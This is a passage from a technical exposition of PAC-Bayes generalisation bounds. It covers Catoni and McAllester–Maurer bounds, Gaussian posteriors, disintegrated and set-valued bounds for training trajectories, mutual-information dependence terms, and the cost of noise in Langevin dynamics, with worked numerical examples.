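$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{\phi(w,S)}\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}\left[e^{\phi(w,S)-\log\frac{dQ}{dP}(w)}\right]\ \ge\ e^{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\phi(w,S)]-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}.$$

The first step turns an average over $P$ into an average over $Q$ by dividing by the density ratio. It is an equality unless $P$ covers regions that $Q$ leaves out. The second step is Jensen's inequality. Taking logarithms gives

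$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\phi(w,S)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{\phi(w,S)}\right].$$

This inequality is one half of a formula due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. The other half is that, for bounded $\phi$, the two sides are equal when $Q$ has density proportional to $e^{\phi}$ with respect to $P$.

The last term depends on the training set but not on $Q$. By Markov's inequality, $\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}[e^{\phi(w,S)}]$ exceeds $1/\zeta$ times its mean with probability at most $\zeta$. So with probability at least $1-\zeta$, for all distributions $Q$ at once,

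$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\phi(w,S)]\le\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log\frac1\zeta+\log\mathbb{E}_S\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\left[e^{\phi(w,S)}\right].$$

Germain, Lacasse and colleagues (2009), in *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Linear Classifiers*, proved this for $\phi$ equal to $n$ times a convex function of the empirical and population risks, and showed that the PAC-Bayes bounds known at the time were special cases. Because the inequality holds for all $Q$ at once, the learner can choose $Q$ after seeing the data.

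We still need to bound the last term. The prior does not depend on $S$, so we can swap the two expectations and average over training sets first, with $w$ held fixed. Hoeffding's inequality then applies, as it did for a vector chosen in advance. The effect of the data on the choice of $w$ appears only in the KL divergence.

Rivasplata and colleagues observe that the proof needs a data-free prior only for this swap. They also allow the prior to depend on $S$, provided that one can bound the exponential average in some other way. In one example, the prior has density proportional to $e^{-\gamma\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)}$ relative to a fixed distribution, so it favours vectors with low training error. A learner that uses this same distribution as its posterior has a KL divergence of zero, and with probability at least $1-\zeta$ its average gap is at most

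$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\left(2+\frac{4\gamma}{\sqrt n}+\log\frac{1+\sqrt e}{\zeta}\right).$$

With 50,000 examples and $\zeta=0.05$, this is 4.5 points for $\gamma=\sqrt n\approx224$ but more than 400 points for $\gamma=n$. The dependence on the data still enters the bound through $\gamma$ instead of the KL divergence. At $\gamma=224$ the density only mildly favours accurate vectors, falling by a factor of about nine for each extra point of training error.

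### Catoni's bound and the McAllester–Maurer bound

Different functions $\phi$ give different bounds. The choice $\phi=\lambda(\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w))$, with $\lambda>0$ fixed in advance, leads to a bound by Olivier Catoni with which Alquier opens his treatment of the subject. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the exponential average by $e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}$, and dividing by $\lambda$ gives, for all $Q$ at once,

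$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[G_S(w)]\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\zeta)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda B^2}{8n}.$$

A small $\lambda$ inflates the first term and a large $\lambda$ the second. At the best value, the right-hand side equals

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}},$$

which is the union bound with the KL divergence in place of $\log M$. But the best $\lambda$ depends on $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ and hence on the data, while the theorem requires a value fixed beforehand. Catoni's monograph, *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007), handles free parameters of this kind by fixing a countable set of values and applying a union bound over them.

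This loosens the bound only slightly. If $\lambda$ is $c$ times its best value, the right-hand side is $(c+1/c)/2$ times its minimum. With candidates spaced by factors of two, one of them lies within a factor $\sqrt2$ of the best value, so the bound grows by at most 6%. The union bound over $J$ candidates also replaces $\log(1/\zeta)$ by $\log(J/\zeta)$.

The McAllester–Maurer bound avoids $\lambda$ altogether. For losses between 0 and 1, take $\phi=2n(\mathcal{R}(w)-\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w))^2$. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so with probability at least $1-\zeta$, for all $Q$,

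$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[G_S(w)]\le\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $2\sqrt n$ is a bound on the exponential average. To derive it, write $\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$ for the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $q$ and $p$ of heads:

$$\mathrm{kl}(q,p)=q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Pinsker's inequality states that $2(p-q)^2\le\mathrm{kl}(q,p)$, so it is enough to bound the average of $e^{n\,\mathrm{kl}(\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w),\mathcal{R}(w))}$ for a fixed $w$. Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), shows by convexity that losses equal to 0 or 1 are the worst case. For these, the number of errors is binomial, the unknown risk cancels, and the average becomes a sum that depends only on $n$. Stirling's formula shows that this sum is at most $2\sqrt n$ for $n\ge8$. The sum is also at least $\sqrt n$, so this step cannot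 give a bound of smaller order. With 50,000 examples, the extra term $\log(2\sqrt n)$ is only 6.1.

Keeping kl instead of applying Pinsker's inequality gives a tighter bound:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)],\,\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\mathcal{R}(w)]\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\log(2\sqrt n/\zeta)}{n}.$$

Germain and colleagues compare the kl bound with a sharper version of Catoni's bound for the 0–1 loss. At the best value of its free parameter, this version equals the kl bound without the extra logarithm. The kl bound therefore avoids the need to choose a parameter, but is looser by that logarithm.

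These bounds differ between the two learners whose output sets have the same Rademacher complexity. A learner that always returns the same vector has a KL divergence of zero if the prior puts all its mass on that vector. With the inputs fixed, the memorising learner returns a different parameter vector for each of the $2^n$ equally likely labellings. The prior probabilities of these vectors add up to at most 1, so the average of $\log\frac{1}{P(w_S)}$ is at least $n\log2$ for any prior. Even without the confidence term, a KL divergence of $n\log2$ gives a bound of 0.59, which is above the true gap of 0.5.

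### Two Gaussians

Gaussians are the usual choice for networks because their KL divergence has a simple formula. If the prior has centre $w_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the posterior has centre $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\frac{\|m-w_0\|^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac d2\left(\frac{s^2}{\sigma^2}+\log\frac{\sigma^2}{s^2}-1\right).$$

The first term depends on how far the centre moved, in units of the prior's width. The second depends on the change in width and is proportional to the number of parameters.

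Suppose a network has a million weights and 50,000 training examples, and training moves the weights a distance of 10. The prior is centred on the random initial weights, which do not depend on the data, and $\sigma=0.1$. The table gives the McAllester–Maurer bound at $\zeta=0.05$ for three posterior widths.

| Posterior standard deviation $s$ | KL divergence | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|
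| 0.10 | 5,000 | 22.4 points |
| 0.09 | 15,361 | 39.2 points |
| 0.05 | 323,147 | 180 points |

When the widths are equal, the divergence depends on the distance but not on the number of weights. If the posterior in the top row made no training errors, the kl form would lower the bound from 22.4 to 9.5 points. Halving the posterior's width adds only 0.32 to the divergence for each weight, but with a million weights this makes the bound vacuous. As $s$ goes to zero, the divergence goes to infinity, so a single trained network has no finite bound of this kind.

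If the posterior is wide, the noisy networks that the bound covers may have much higher training error than the network at the centre. With $s=0.1$, the noise typically moves the weight vector by $s\sqrt d=100$, ten times as far as training did. For an $L$-Lipschitz loss, Alquier bounds the increase by $Ls\sqrt d$. A useful bound requires a region of parameter space where the network tolerates a lot of noise.

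For linear classifiers, Germain and colleagues set both standard deviations to 1, which reduces the divergence to $\frac12\|m-w_0\|^2$. With $w_0=0$, minimising their version of Catoni's bound is then the same as training a support vector machine, except that a smooth, non-convex loss replaces the hinge loss. A support vector machine is a standard linear classifier that penalises the squared length of its weights. They also try choosing $w_0$ on half the training data, which is valid because the bound then uses only the other half.

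### A guarantee for one draw

The bounds so far concern an average over the posterior, but a user typically draws one vector and keeps it. Rivasplata and colleagues give a version for that single draw, known as a disintegrated bound. With probability at least $1-\zeta$ over both the training set $S$ and the draw $w\sim Q_S$,

$$\phi(w,S)\le\log\frac{A_\phi}{\zeta}+\log\frac{dQ_S}{dP}(w).$$

Here $A_\phi$ is the exponential average from the earlier bounds, which is the mean of $e^{\phi(w',S)}$ when $w'$ is drawn from the prior independently of $S$.

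The proof is even shorter than the previous one and doesn't use Jensen's inequality. When $w$ is drawn from $Q_S$, the change of measure shows that the mean of $e^{\phi(w,S)-\log\frac{dQ_S}{dP}(w)}$ is at most $A_\phi$. Applying Markov's inequality to this variable gives the result.

The KL divergence is replaced by the log density ratio at the drawn vector, which varies from draw to draw. In the Gaussian example with equal widths, this log ratio has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 100, so a draw one standard deviation above the mean loosens the bound by only about 1%.

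More seriously, the bound no longer holds for all posteriors at once. The proof now applies Markov's inequality to a variable that involves $Q_S$, so one must fix the rule that turns $S$ into $Q_S$ before seeing $S$. Someone who trains with ten learning rates and reports the best result needs a union bound over the ten rules. Dupuis and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, a disintegrated bound cannot hold for all posteriors at once.

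That is right when a single probability covers both the training set and the draw. A theorem in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* separates the two, which lets the user choose $Q$ after seeing the data, though still before seeing the draw. By Markov's inequality, with probability at least $1-\zeta_1$ over training sets, $\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}[e^{\phi(w,S)}]$ is at most $1/\zeta_1$ times its mean. For such a training set, a second use of the inequality shows that, for every $Q$, a draw from $Q$ satisfies the bound with probability at least $1-\zeta_2$. The confidence term is $\log\frac{1}{\zeta_1}+\log\frac{1}{\zeta_2}$, which is 6.0 when $\zeta_1$ and $\zeta_2$ are both 0.05, compared with 3.0 for a single probability of 0.05.

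Neither version covers the vector $m$ at the centre of the posterior, but for linear classifiers a bound on its error follows from the bound on the average. If the posterior is symmetric about $m$, the majority vote of its classifiers agrees with the classifier $m$ on every input. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the classifiers are wrong, so the error rate of $m$ is at most twice the posterior's average. Germain and colleagues use this to turn a 10% bound on the average error, for example, into a 20% bound for $m$. In deep networks, the majority vote does not always agree with the classifier at the centre, so this argument does not apply in general.

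### Priors and posteriors over sets

The change-of-measure argument also works when $w$ is replaced by a set of vectors, and Dupuis and colleagues apply it to this case. The prior $\pi$ is then a data-independent distribution over subsets of $\mathbb{R}^d$, and the posterior $\rho_S$ is the distribution of the set that the algorithm produces from $S$. For SGD, $\rho_S$ describes how the trajectory varies with the order of the batches for a fixed training set.

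The expectations are defined only if the functions inside them are measurable. Dupuis and colleagues ensure this by working with closed sets, generating the σ-algebra from the events that the random set intersects a given open set, and assuming that the loss is continuous in $w$.

Let $\Phi(\mathcal{W},S)$ be a function of a set and a training sample, and let $A_\Phi$ be its exponential average, the mean of $e^{\Phi(\mathcal{W}',S)}$ when the set $\mathcal{W}'$ comes from the prior, independently of $S$. Their Theorem 6 has an averaged and a disintegrated form. With probability at least $1-\zeta$ over $S$,

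$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}\sim\rho_S}[\Phi(\mathcal{W},S)]\le\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)+\log\frac{A_\Phi}{\zeta},$$

and with probability at least $1-\zeta$ over $S$ and $\mathcal{W}\sim\rho_S$,

$$\Phi(\mathcal{W},S)\le\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})+\log\frac{A_\Phi}{\zeta}.$$

The averaged form applies to the mean over all runs the algorithm might make on the same data, whereas the disintegrated form applies to the actual run.

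Suppose training always follows one of 1,000 possible trajectories, and the prior gives each the same probability. If the data determine the trajectory, the log density ratio is $\log1{,}000\approx6.9$. If the trajectory instead depends on a random batch order that makes each one equally likely whatever the data, then $\rho_S=\pi$ and the log density ratio is zero, even if the run visits the same vectors. The term is much harder to determine for real training, and Leroux and colleagues report that no usable bound on it exists for ordinary SGD or Adam.

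The theorem also fixes the swap of training points with ghost points, the step where the Rademacher proof failed for trajectories. In $A_\Phi$, the set is drawn from $\pi$ independently of $S$, so both the swap and McDiarmid's inequality are valid.

### The worst-case gap by itself

The obvious choice is $\Phi=\lambda G_S(\mathcal{W})$. To bound the exponential average, Dupuis and colleagues carry out the ghost-sample argument inside the exponential. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the two samples, which turns $\lambda$ into $2\lambda$. Their Theorem 10 is the result. In its disintegrated form, with probability at least $1-\zeta$,

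$$\lambda G_S(\mathcal{W})\le\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})+\log\frac1\zeta+M(\lambda),$$

where $M(\lambda)=\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{2\lambda V}\big]$. Here $V$ is the highest score that any vector in a set $\mathcal{W}'$ reaches against one draw of the random signs, so its average over the signs is $\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W}')$. The expectation is over the signs, the training set and $\mathcal{W}'$, which comes from the prior.

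The theorem holds for unbounded losses as long as the expectations exist. Its weakness is that $M(\lambda)$ averages over sets drawn from the prior. The set $\mathcal{W}$ that training produced appears only in the density ratio, so the simplicity of a trajectory does not itself tighten the bound.

For finite sets and losses between 0 and $B$, the calculation behind Massart's lemma gives

$$M(\lambda)\le\log\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}'\sim\pi}|\mathcal{W}'|+\frac{2\lambda^2B^2}{n},$$

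where $|\mathcal{W}'|$ is the number of vectors in the set. Suppose that, under the prior, half of all runs stop after 100 steps and half after a million. The first term is then 13.1 for every run. For a run that stopped after 100 steps, the logarithm of the number of vectors it visited is only 4.6.

The averaging causes no problem if every run has $T$ steps, because the first term is then at most $\log T$. Dupuis and colleagues use Theorem 10 in this way for a noisy version of SGD. With 1,000 equally likely trajectories of 5,000 steps each, the density ratio and the set size together contribute $\log 1{,}000+\log 5{,}000=\log 5{,}000{,}000$, the same term that a union bound over all five million vectors would give.

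For finite sets, however, the constant is larger than necessary. The exponential of a maximum is at most the sum of the exponentials, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the mean of each by $e^{\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}$. This replaces $2\lambda^2B^2/n$ with $\lambda^2B^2/(8n)$, which is sixteen times smaller, and tightens the bound by a factor of four at the best $\lambda$. The ghost sample is worth using only when the set is infinite or its vectors have similar losses.

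### Subtracting the Rademacher complexity

To obtain the complexity of the set that training produced, Dupuis and colleagues subtract it inside $\Phi$:

$$\Phi(\mathcal{W},S)=\lambda\big(G_S(\mathcal{W})-2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\big).$$

The exponential average now involves only the difference between the gap and twice the complexity. The proof of the Rademacher bound used the same difference. If the set does not depend on $S$, this difference has mean at most zero, and replacing one training point changes it by at most $3B/n$.

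McDiarmid's inequality has an exponential form. If replacing the $i$-th point changes $f(S)$ by at most $c_i$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[e^{\lambda(f(S)-\mathbb{E}f(S))}\right]\le e^{\lambda^2(c_1^2+\dots+c_n^2)/8}.$$

With $c_i=3B/n$ for all $n$ points, the squares add up to $9B^2/n$ and the right-hand side is $e^{9\lambda^2B^2/(8n)}$. The same limit holds for every set, simple or complicated, so averaging over the prior leaves it unchanged. Dividing by $\lambda$ and moving the Rademacher complexity to the right gives Theorem 11. With probability at least $1-\zeta$ over $S$ and $\mathcal{W}\sim\rho_S$,

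$$G_S(\mathcal{W})\le2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})+\frac1\lambda\left(\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})+\log\frac1\zeta\right)+\frac{9\lambda B^2}{8n}.$$

The averaged form replaces $G_S(\mathcal{W})$ and $2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})$ with their expectations over $\mathcal{W}\sim\rho_S$, and the log density ratio with $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)$. Evaluating its complexity term would take many training runs on the same data, whereas the disintegrated form needs the complexity of only one trajectory.

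Theorem 11 uses the ordinary Rademacher complexity of the trajectory, and the density ratio accounts for the dependence on the data. Unlike the bound by Foster and colleagues, the theorem doesn't require retraining on mixed samples or an assumption about how stable the sets are.

The proof uses only the facts that $G_S(\mathcal{W})-2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})$ has mean at most zero for a fixed set and changes little when one training point changes. Any other function with these two properties gives a bound with the same dependence term. Dupuis and colleagues also use this approach to derive a lower bound on the worst absolute gap.

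### Choosing λ and recovering the classical bounds

If we knew the dependence term in advance, we could choose the best $\lambda$ in the averaged form, and the last two terms would become

$$3B\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

In general the KL divergence depends on the data. Dupuis and colleagues therefore adapt an argument from earlier PAC-Bayes work to obtain a bound without $\lambda$:

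$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}\sim\rho_S}[G_S(\mathcal{W})]\le\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{W}\sim\rho_S}[2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})]+6B\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)+\log(2/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

The constant is twice as large as with the best $\lambda$, but choosing $\lambda$ from a short list of candidates avoids most of this increase. With 50,000 examples, $B=1$ and $\zeta=0.05$, six values spaced by factors of two cover every case in which the bound with the best $\lambda$ is below 1. The table shows the contribution of the last two terms under each approach, with the least favourable case given for the six values.

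| $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)$ | Best $\lambda$, known in advance | Six fixed values of $\lambda$ | Formula with $6B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 points | 2.2 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 9.6 points | 10.3 points | 19.3 points |
| 1,000 | 30.0 points | 31.9 points | 60.1 points |
| 10,000 | 94.9 points | 100.6 points | 189.8 points |

For a run of 5,000 steps, Massart's lemma bounds the Rademacher term by 1.8 points under the 0–1 loss, so a KL divergence of 100 or more affects the generalisation bound far more than the complexity of the trajectory does.

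The classical Rademacher bound covers the case in which the set is the same for every sample. The prior and the posterior then both put all their mass on that set, so the dependence term is zero. The best $\lambda$ no longer depends on the data, and with this $\lambda$ Theorem 11 becomes exactly the classical bound, including the constant $3B$ in its confidence term. The formula with $6B$ gives a worse constant here, which is why Dupuis and colleagues leave $\lambda$ free in most of their theorems.

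The classical PAC-Bayes setting is the case in which every set contains a single vector. The Rademacher complexity is then zero, and Theorem 11 has the form of Catoni's bound but with $9\lambda B^2/(8n)$ in place of $\lambda B^2/(8n)$, which makes it three times as loose at the best $\lambda$. It is looser because the general limit of $3B/n$ allows for changes in the Rademacher complexity, which here stays at zero. Applying Theorem 6 to $\lambda G_S(\mathcal{W})$ and then using Hoeffding's inequality recovers Catoni's bound with its original constant.

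### The Gibbs–Rademacher posterior

The averaged bounds hold for all posteriors at once, so one can choose the posterior that minimises them. For single vectors, minimising Catoni's bound on the population risk means minimising $\mathbb{E}_{w\sim Q}[\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)]+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)/\lambda$. By the equality case of the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the minimiser is the Gibbs posterior, whose density relative to the prior is proportional to $e^{-\lambda\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)}$. It stays close to the prior when $\lambda$ is small and concentrates on the vectors with the lowest training error as $\lambda$ grows.

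For sets, the largest population risk is at most the largest empirical risk plus the worst-case gap. Dupuis and colleagues combine this with the averaged form of Theorem 11 and minimise in the same way. The result is what they call the Gibbs–Rademacher posterior:

$$\frac{d\rho_S^{(\lambda)}}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})\propto\exp\Big(-\lambda\big[\sup_{w\in\mathcal{W}}\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(w)+2\,\mathrm{Rad}_S(\mathcal{W})\big]\Big).$$

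It favours sets in which even the worst vector fits the training data well and whose losses correlate only weakly with random signs. Suppose two sets are equally likely under the prior. The first has a largest training error of 5% and a Rademacher complexity of 0.02, and the second has 4% and 0.05. The exponents are $-0.09\lambda$ and $-0.14\lambda$, so at $\lambda=100$ the first set is about 150 times as likely as the second, despite its higher training error.

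SGD does not sample from this distribution, and sampling from it directly would require computing a Rademacher complexity for every candidate set. Dupuis and colleagues leave to future work the question of whether optimising the posterior over sets can produce non-vacuous bounds.

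## How strongly the trained set depends on the data

The size of the density ratio $\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}$ depends on the prior as well as on the algorithm. To compare their dependence term with those of earlier papers, Dupuis and colleagues choose the average posterior as the prior:

$$\pi(A)=\mathbb{E}_S[\rho_S(A)].$$

Drawing a trajectory from this prior means collecting a new training set and training on it. The theorems allow this prior because it depends on $\mu$ but not on $S$, although nobody can compute it without knowing $\mu$. The average of $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)$ over training sets then equals the mutual information between the training set and the trajectory, and no other prior gives a smaller average.

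### Total mutual information

A bound for a single run needs a limit on the density ratio itself, which an average does not give. The total mutual information provides one:

$$I_\infty(S,\mathcal{W}_S)=\log\sup_A\frac{\mathbb{P}_{S,\mathcal{W}_S}(A)}{\mathbb{P}_S\otimes\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{W}_S}(A)}.$$

The event $A$ may involve both the training set and the trajectory, for example "the last network labels every point of $S$ correctly". The numerator is the probability of $A$ when the trajectory comes from training on $S$, and the denominator is its probability when the trajectory comes from training on an independent sample.

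To see that $I_\infty$ bounds the log density ratio, note that $S$ has the same distribution in the numerator and the denominator. The density of the first distribution relative to the second is therefore $\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})$, where $\pi$ is the average posterior. The largest ratio of probabilities equals the largest value of this density, ignoring cases of probability zero. So, with probability one,

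$$\log\frac{d\rho_S}{d\pi}(\mathcal{W})\le I_\infty(S,\mathcal{W}_S).$$

Since $I_\infty$ is a fixed number, one can choose the best $\lambda$ before seeing the data. The dependence term in the bound is then $3B\sqrt{(I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta))/(2n)}$, the form Andreeva and colleagues use.

The disadvantage of $I_\infty$ is that rare cases can determine it. Suppose 99% of training sets lead to one default trajectory, and the rest are split evenly among a million others. The mutual information is 0.19, but $I_\infty$ is $\log 10^8\approx18.4$. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses $I_\infty$ because it gives high-probability bounds, and notes that ordinary mutual information could replace it in bounds on the expected gap.

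Earlier papers used several versions of this term. Şimşekli and colleagues (2020) used roughly the dependence between $S$ and the centres of a cover of the trajectory. Hodgkinson and colleagues (2022) used $I_\infty(S,\mathcal{W}_S)$, and Dupuis and colleagues (2023) used the largest of several terms for covers in a data-dependent pseudometric. The 2024 paper lists its log density ratio as the smallest of these terms, but its proof compares the ratio only with $I_\infty(S,\mathcal{W}_S)$. The 2020 term may be smaller than the ratio, because centres that depend only on the trajectory, as they can with Euclidean distance, cannot contain more information about $S$ than the trajectory does. Covers in a data-dependent pseudometric also use $S$ directly, so their centres can contain more information about $S$ than the trajectory does.

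### When the term is infinite

A learner receives $n$ independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1 and returns their average $w$, and its loss on a number $z$ is $(w-z)^2$. Its generalisation gap is $1/(6n)$ on average, or 0.00017 for 1,000 numbers. Yet the dependence term is infinite, because the sample determines $w$ exactly and any prior gives probability zero to almost every possible value. Rounding $w$ to two decimals barely affects the loss but leaves only 101 possible values, so a uniform prior reduces the term to $\log101\approx4.6$.

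Plain SGD has the same problem. If the initial weights, the number of steps and the batch size are fixed, a given training set allows only finitely many batch orders, so $\rho_S$ puts all its mass on finitely many trajectories. Suppose that, for any trajectory specified in advance, the probability that $S$ can produce it is zero. A prior can give positive probability to at most countably many trajectories, and the probability that $S$ can produce any of these is also zero, by a union bound. For almost every $S$, the prior therefore gives probability zero to every trajectory that training could produce, so the density ratio does not exist, and both the KL divergence and $I_\infty$ are infinite.

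Dupuis and colleagues assume that the density ratio exists, which they say holds if every open set of training sets has positive probability and $\rho_S(A)$ varies continuously with $S$ for every $A$. Plain SGD on continuous data generally violates the continuity condition, although they describe such assumptions as mild. If $A$ contains only one trajectory, a tiny change in the data can reduce the probability of $A$ from positive to zero.

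The argument for SGD assumes exact arithmetic and continuous data. It can also fail if a whole range of training sets gives the same gradients, for instance if every gradient is zero. Gaussian initial weights do not help if the trajectory contains two consecutive iterates, because the second has only finitely many possible values given the first and the training set, but usually varies continuously across training sets. Random initial weights can help if only the last iterate is used, since it has a density when the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough to make each update invertible.

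On a computer, data and weights have finitely many possible values, so $I_\infty$ is finite, but it can be very large. If a trajectory identifies its training set up to the order of the examples, the density ratio is one over the probability of that unordered training set, regardless of any randomness from the batch order. For 50,000 distinct examples, the logarithm of this ratio averages 50,000 times the entropy of one example, minus about 9.8 per example because their order does not matter. The entropy of a photograph is far greater than 9.8, so the logarithm remains very large.

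Andreeva and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are not fully computable because they know of no technique for evaluating this information. Tuci and colleagues replace the information term with a stability assumption.

### A budget of n/18

With $B=1$, the dependence part of the bound is below 0.5 only if

$$I_\infty+\log\frac1\zeta<\frac{n}{18}.$$

For 50,000 training examples, the limit is about 2,800 nats. A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, so the limit is about 4,000 bits, or 0.08 bits per example.

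Under a uniform prior over quantised weights, the log density ratio far exceeds this budget. For a single known vector of ten million 32-bit weights, it is 222 million nats, about 80,000 times the budget. Even with one bit per weight, it is 6.9 million nats, and the budget would cover only 4,000 of the ten million weights.

A better prior can reduce the term, but the error rates set a lower limit. Suppose training always reaches zero training error and always returns a network that misclassifies a fraction $r$ of new examples. Let $A$ be the event that the network makes no errors on $S$. Its probability is 1 after training on $S$, but $(1-r)^n$ after training on a separate sample. Hence

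$$I_\infty\ge n\log\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

The Inception network of Zhang and colleagues had 100% training accuracy and 85.75% test accuracy on the true labels. If every run behaves this way, $I_\infty$ is at least 7,700 nats and the dependence part of the bound is at least 83 percentage points, while the gap between training and test accuracy is only about 14 points. For a network that fits its training data perfectly, $I_\infty$ can stay within the budget of $n/18$ only if the true error rate is below 5.4%.

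Part of this looseness comes from the constant 3. For a finite trajectory of $T$ iterates, applying Hoeffding's inequality to each one gives

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log T+I_\infty+\log(1/\zeta)}{2n}}$$

for the whole bound. The budget rises to about $n/2$, or 25,000 nats, and the lower limit for the Inception network falls to 28 points.

### Langevin dynamics

Gaussian noise in the updates makes the density ratio finite and gives it an explicit formula. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with such noise:

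$$W_k=W_{k-1}-\eta_k\hat g_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\eta_k}{\beta}}\,\epsilon_k.$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the step size, $\hat g_k$ is the gradient on a batch, and $\epsilon_k$ is a vector of independent standard Gaussians. A larger inverse temperature $\beta$ means less noise. As the step size shrinks, full-batch SGLD approaches continuous Langevin dynamics, which is the stochastic differential equation from the first section with $\sigma=\sqrt{2/\beta}$.

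For the prior, Dupuis and colleagues take a random walk with the same starting point and the same noise but no gradient. Given the current weights and the batch, the next iterate is Gaussian under both SGLD and the prior, with variance $2\eta_k/\beta$ in each coordinate. The two centres differ by $\eta_k\hat g_k$. The formula for two Gaussians therefore gives a KL divergence of $\beta\eta_k\|\hat g_k\|^2/4$ for this step. KL divergences add up along a sequence, and discarding the batches and the order of the iterates cannot increase them, so

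$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho_S\|\pi)\le\frac\beta4\sum_{k=1}^T\eta_k\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat g_k\|^2.$$

For the continuous process, Girsanov's theorem gives the density ratio between two diffusions with the same noise but different drifts. The sum becomes the integral $\frac\beta4\int\mathbb{E}\|\nabla\widehat{\mathcal{R}}_S(W_t)\|^2dt$, which is exactly the KL divergence between the two distributions over paths.

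This bound requires a starting point that does not depend on the training data. Andreeva and colleagues record trajectories that start from an already trained network, so even if they had used SGLD, the bound would also have to include the gradients from the earlier training.

If no gradient is longer than $L$, the KL divergence is at most $\beta L^2\tau/4$, where $\tau=\eta_1+\dots+\eta_T$ is the total training time. Dupuis and colleagues combine this with their bound for finite sets. With probability at least $1-\zeta$ over training sets, the worst-case gap over the trajectory, averaged over the algorithm's randomness, is at most

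$$2B\sqrt{\frac{4\log(T/\zeta)+\beta L^2\tau}{2n}}.$$

Using Hoeffding's inequality without a ghost sample makes this four times smaller. The table gives both versions for 50,000 examples, 5,000 steps of size 0.01, $B=L=1$ and $\zeta=0.05$. The last column is the standard deviation of the total noise that each weight receives.

| $\beta$ | Largest KL divergence | Published bound | Bound with Hoeffding's inequality | Noise per weight |
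|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,250 | 45 points | 11 points | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 12,500 | 141 points | 35 points | 0.32 |
| 2,000 | 25,000 | 200 points | 50 points | 0.22 |
| 50,000 | 625,000 | 1,000 points | 250 points | 0.04 |

The same calculation gives the density ratio for a single run. Its logarithm varies around the KL divergence with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, or 224 at $\beta=2{,}000$, so a bound for one run is nearly the same.

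For the continuous process, Dupuis and colleagues also bound the Rademacher complexity of the path. They divide the time interval into short pieces, bound how far the weights move within each, and apply Massart's lemma to the endpoints. The resulting bound depends on the number of weights only through a logarithm, so the term for the trained set's dependence on the data dominates.

### The cost of the noise

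In the table, the tighter bound is at most 50 points only when $\beta$ is about 2,000 or less. For a network with ten million weights, the noise at $\beta=2{,}000$ moves the weight vector by about 700. The gradient steps together move it by at most $L\tau=50$, so they cannot undo this. If the initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.03, their vector has a length of only 95, so the final weights are mostly noise.

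Other step sizes or training times do not avoid the problem. The typical squared distance due to noise is $2d\tau/\beta$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared total length of the gradient steps is on average at most $4\tau/\beta$ times the bound on the KL divergence. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{\text{distance due to noise}}{\text{total length of gradient steps}}\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{2\,\mathrm{KL}}},$$

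where KL stands for the sum of squared gradients above. For a bound below 0.5 this sum must be less than about $n/2$, so the ratio must be at least $\sqrt{d/n}$. That is 14 for ten million weights and 50,000 examples, but only 0.014 for a spam filter with ten weights.

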